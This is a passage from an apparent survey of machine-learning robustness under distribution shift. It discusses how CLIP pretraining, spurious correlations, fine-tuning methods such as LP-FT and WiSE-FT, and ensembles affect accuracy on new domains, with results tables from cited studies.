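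Selectors in other fields also often gain little over a good fixed choice. *Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems via Meta-Learning on Algorithm Characteristics* (2025) describes a selector that chooses among algorithms for recommending products or music. On average over six datasets, it closed 10.5% of the gap between the best single algorithm and a perfect choice. It closed almost 30% of the gap on the best dataset, but on some others it did worse than the best single algorithm.

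## Does the choice matter less with large pretrained models?

Large-scale pretraining makes the choice of algorithm less important under some shifts but not others. When the target differs from the source mainly in style, and the pretraining data included that style, the best methods score within about a point of each other. Under spurious correlations, the choice can still change worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. A bad choice of fine-tuning method can also undo much of the benefit of pretraining.

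### Why pretraining could replace a robust algorithm

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model trained on web data to give each image numbers similar to those of its own caption. It can therefore classify images without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing an image with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the class whose caption is closest.

Suppose a developer has photographs of animals and the target data contains sketches. For a network trained only on her photographs, sketches are an unseen attribute value. They are not unseen for CLIP, because its training data included many drawings. CLIP has probably also learned features for both the animal and the background, so she only has to fit a classifier that uses the right ones. If both points hold, an algorithm for learning robust features would add little.

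Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested how much CLIP depends on having seen the target's style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, which they then used to select 57 million natural images from a much larger collection. They trained one CLIP model on these images and others on equally large sets that included renditions. The table gives percentage accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

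| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data excluded them. The random sample did almost as well as the mixtures although only about 8% to 14% of its images were clearly renditions, so a modest share of renditions is enough. Adding more natural images did not help, and the gap stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. CLIP therefore handles sketches well mainly because its pretraining data included images like them, so sketches were no longer an unseen attribute value.

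The benefit of pretraining depends on what the pretraining data contain. Microscope images of tissue are rarer on the web than sketches. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), zero-shot CLIP scored 50.5% on the source hospitals of Camelyon17 and 51.6% on the target hospital, about the same as guessing between the two classes.

### Targets that the pretrained model already recognises

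Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned a CLIP model with ten methods, and two combinations of them, on five of the DomainBed datasets. They divided the test images by how closely CLIP had matched each image with its correct class before fine-tuning. Their measure is the cosine similarity

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

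where u is CLIP's vector for the image and v its vector for a caption with the class name. They called images with a score above 0.21 well aligned and those between 0.15 and 0.21 poorly aligned. They discarded images below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and above 0.4, because these often showed the class name in writing.

This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than an image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data did. The model must therefore have learned to connect similar images with the right words, not just have been trained on them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for some of the methods.

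| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Zero-shot, without fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| MPA | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO and MPA together | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training on the target as well | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

MPA averages the network's parameters over the later part of training. MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, and CLIPood does something similar with the parameters and outputs.

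The differences between methods are larger here than in the original DomainBed study, where the best average was 0.2 points above ERM's. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 6 points compared with using CLIP as is, and CORAL did no better. But matching the method to the dataset would have gained almost nothing. CLIPood was the best of the ten single methods, or within 0.1 points of the best, on every dataset, so picking the best method for each one would have raised the average by about 0.02 points over CLIPood's.

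Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit what the model learned in pretraining and learn few new features that carry over to the target. The low accuracy on poorly aligned images supports this, but it is partly because these images are harder in general. Even training on the target gives only 75.8% on them, and in many the object is small. About two thirds of the remaining gap between CLIPood and training on the target comes from one dataset, Terra Incognita. On its poorly aligned wildlife photographs, CLIPood scored 19.9%, while training on the target gave 83.2%. On Office-Home, CLIPood scored slightly higher than training on the target.

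Later comparisons also find small differences among the leading methods. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), the three best methods on a ResNet50 version of CLIP scored 70.9%, 70.7% and 70.6%, against 62.5% for zero-shot classification. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the gains of several existing methods shrink to almost nothing, or become losses, when the pretrained network is strong. The paper's own method kept its gains, but researchers' comparisons tend to favour the methods they invented.

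Some of this convergence may come from easy benchmarks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) fitted linear classifiers to the features of pretrained networks and tested them on PACS. Ordinary training reached 95.0% with a small CLIP model and 98.6% with the largest. With the largest model, no algorithm can beat ordinary training by more than 1.4 points, however useful it might be on a harder target.

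### Spurious correlations after pretraining

Pretraining can't be expected to help equally with every shift. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish targets that contain new kinds of input from targets that only change how often familiar inputs occur. They analyse logistic regression trained by gradient descent, where pretraining determines the initial weights. If the loss has a minimum, the final weights are

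ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to all source inputs),

where w₀ is the vector of initial weights and w* depends only on the source data. Every gradient step is a combination of source inputs, so training can't change the weights in any other direction.

Suppose a model scores each scan as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and diagnoses pneumonia when the score is positive. x₁ measures cloudiness, and x₂ measures an artefact. Because x₂ is zero in every source scan, training sets w₁ to 2 but does not change w₂. If pretraining has set w₂ to 0, the model ignores the artefact, whereas a random start might have set w₂ to 1.5. At a new hospital, a pneumonia patient's scan has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2. The pretrained model scores it 2 and diagnoses pneumonia correctly, but the other model scores it −1 and misses the pneumonia. If the artefact had varied in the source scans and correlated with the diagnosis, the source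 data would have determined both weights, and both models would have learned the same correlation.

The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but experiments gave similar results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's target accuracy exceeds that expected of a model trained from scratch with the same source accuracy. Pretraining produced substantial effective robustness when the target contained upside-down images or colour tints that were absent from the source. It produced almost none when a tint was correlated with the label in the source, or when the class frequencies changed. Pretraining also helped little under a natural shift. None of 55 pretrained models had an effective robustness above 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles ImageNet.

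Pretraining can help even when effective robustness is low, because it can raise accuracy on both source and target without changing the relation between them. This may partly explain why Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining often helped under spurious correlations too.

Larger networks don't reliably remove the differences between algorithms either. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) compared ERM with JTT and a new method, MARLA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

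| Dataset | Pretrained network | ERM | JTT | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-101 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 79.1 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-152 | 72.2 | 70.9 | 81.5 |
| CelebA | ResNet-101 | 48.9 | 61.4 | 78.3 |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 47.4 | 53.3 | 73.1 |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 73.0 | 68.9 | 74.3 |

On CelebA, MARLA beat ERM by more than 25 points with both networks. On MultiNLI, its lead over ERM was smaller than its standard deviation of 2.9 points, and JTT did worse than ERM. These networks are small by current standards, but Jiang and Teney got similar results with CLIP features. ERM's error on CelebA was about 18 points above that of oracle selection with both CLIP and ResNet18.

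*STaR-DRO* (2026) extends the comparison to language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Within the Llama family, the differences between training objectives were largest for the largest model. For that model, standard group-robust training did better than ordinary fine-tuning, and the paper's version had an average loss per group 34.4% below that of the standard version. These are validation losses, which can fall because a model becomes better calibrated, so they don't show how many errors the method prevented.

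Large models rely on spurious correlations even without fine-tuning. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* collected 124 kinds from questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. The best of 15 vision-language models in 2025 answered 37.1% of the benchmark's questions correctly. This doesn't measure how common such errors are, because the benchmark was built from GPT-4o's mistakes. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples that emphasised spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, apparently by teaching the model to look at the whole image.

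Pretraining can also reduce the amount of data needed to train a model that doesn't rely on a spurious correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took portraits of women from CelebA and edited the hair colour so that each person appeared once as blond and once as not blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave a more robust model than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, even though the 64 images included no men. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy. CLIP's pretrained features already captured men's faces, so the edited images could be used just to remove the link between gender and hair colour.

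In another experiment, on satellite images, DFR and pretraining each improved robustness and mostly corrected different errors, so combining them worked best. A developer who uses DFR still has to decide how to balance the groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that this decision greatly affected worst-group accuracy with a pretrained vision transformer.

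### How to fine-tune

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared three training methods in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Full fine-tuning trains the whole network, linear probing trains only a new last layer, and LP-FT trains the last layer first and then the whole network. They selected all settings by source accuracy. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, except in the last row.

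| Shift | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a close imitation of it | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another photo collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Animals to other subtypes of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
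| Average over all ten targets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average source accuracy | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing only on the two targets that closely resemble their sources. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning also won on the shift to other animal subtypes, by 71% to 66%. Linear probing is therefore the better choice when the shift is large and the pretrained features are good, and full fine-tuning is better otherwise.

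Full fine-tuning can damage good features. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the feature z = x₁ + x₂. In the source data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing learns to multiply z by 2, which is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the feature together. If the multiplier starts at zero and the steps are very small, training ends with a multiplier of about 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂. The output is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct for the source data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero. LP-FT does linear probing first, so full fine-tuning starts with the multiplier at 2, where there is no error to correct and the feature stays intact.

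LP-FT did less well in Teterwak and colleagues' experiments, scoring 66.3%, only 0.8 points above ERM. The datasets and settings differed, and the settings may matter a lot. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues found in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) that small changes to hyperparameters such as the learning rate could change target accuracy substantially, and that source accuracy didn't reveal the best values. The developer therefore still faces the validation problem.

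The learning rate can also distort comparisons between methods. LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small additions to them, often with a different learning rate from full fine-tuning. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compared the two at the same four learning rates, with five seeds and two datasets. LoRA generally kept much more of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 than full fine-tuning did. This result measures how much CLIP forgets other tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about performance on the fine-tuning task under a shift.

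When labelled target data are available, choosing which part of the network to retrain is a form of algorithm selection, because the best choice depends on the shift. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that retraining only the early layers can work best when the images are corrupted. An automatic rule for choosing the layers consistently beat full fine-tuning but did worse than the best hand-picked layers.

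### Combining models instead of choosing one

A developer who can't decide between two models can combine them. Wortsman and colleagues average the parameters of the pretrained model, θ₀, and the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The recommended α for WiSE-FT is 0.5 when the developer has no better information. The method adds no computation when the model is in use, because the result is a single network. On six shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, it raised target accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered source accuracy by at most 0.3 points. In 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* still included it among its baselines.

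Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks usually fails because the same parameter can play a different role in each. Averaging a fine-tuned model with its pretrained original works because fine-tuning usually stays close enough to the original that accuracy remains high on the straight line between the two. But in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), an equal-weight average was no longer close to the best choice, possibly because the paper's new training method had moved the parameters too far. The pretrained model also has to be useful. On Camelyon17, zero-shot CLIP does no better than guessing, so there is little reason to average it with the fine-tuned model.

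An ensemble averages the outputs of several models. This works even if the models have nothing in common, but running ten models takes ten times as much computation as running one. The gain depends on whether the models make different errors. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if they all err on the same images.

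Under a spurious correlation, the models are likely to make the same errors. In the drawings example, every successful ERM run learns to follow colour, so an ensemble of a hundred such models still scores 10% when the colours reverse. The result of Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggests that starting from different pretrained models may not help either, because the starting point doesn't affect what the model learns about inputs like those in the source.

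Adding a model that relies on shape doesn't necessarily help. When colour and shape indicate different classes, the colour model gives the class indicated by colour a probability of 90%, and the shape model gives it 25%. The average is 57.5%, so the ensemble follows colour on every drawing. If the developer reduces the colour model's weight below about 38%, the ensemble follows shape on every drawing, so choosing the weight amounts to choosing between the two models.

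Ensembles and parameter averaging are better suited to differences that come from chance in training, such as those D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of the same network. MPA, which averages parameters from only one training run, beat ERM by 6 points on the images that Teterwak and colleagues classed as poorly aligned. SWAD is similar but uses source validation to decide which part of the run to average. It scored about 2 points lower than MPA on those images, which Teterwak and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the source.

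### Why Y|X shifts remain

Pretraining can improve a model's description of the input, but it can't supply information that the input lacks. In the heart-failure example, a better network might recognise the cloudy pattern more reliably, but it would still give the same probability for the same scan at both hospitals. Fine-tuning on one hospital's labels would push that probability towards the right value for that hospital only.

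The missing information sometimes exists outside the image. If the developer adds the hospital's name to the input X, the right answer can differ between hospitals without any change in P(Y|X). Pretraining could then help if the model had learned something relevant about that hospital. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proposes a method that uses domain information in this way, and its gains on PACS were marginal for the largest networks. But a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch, so PACS can't show whether the method would help when the labels depend on the domain.

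The limit matters most for tables, where Liu and colleagues found that Y|X shifts caused most of the large losses. Their model of Californian incomes did much better in Puerto Rico once the data included how well people speak English. Without that column or the person's location, even a model pretrained on every other census table would have to predict the same income for a Californian and a Puerto Rican with identical records.
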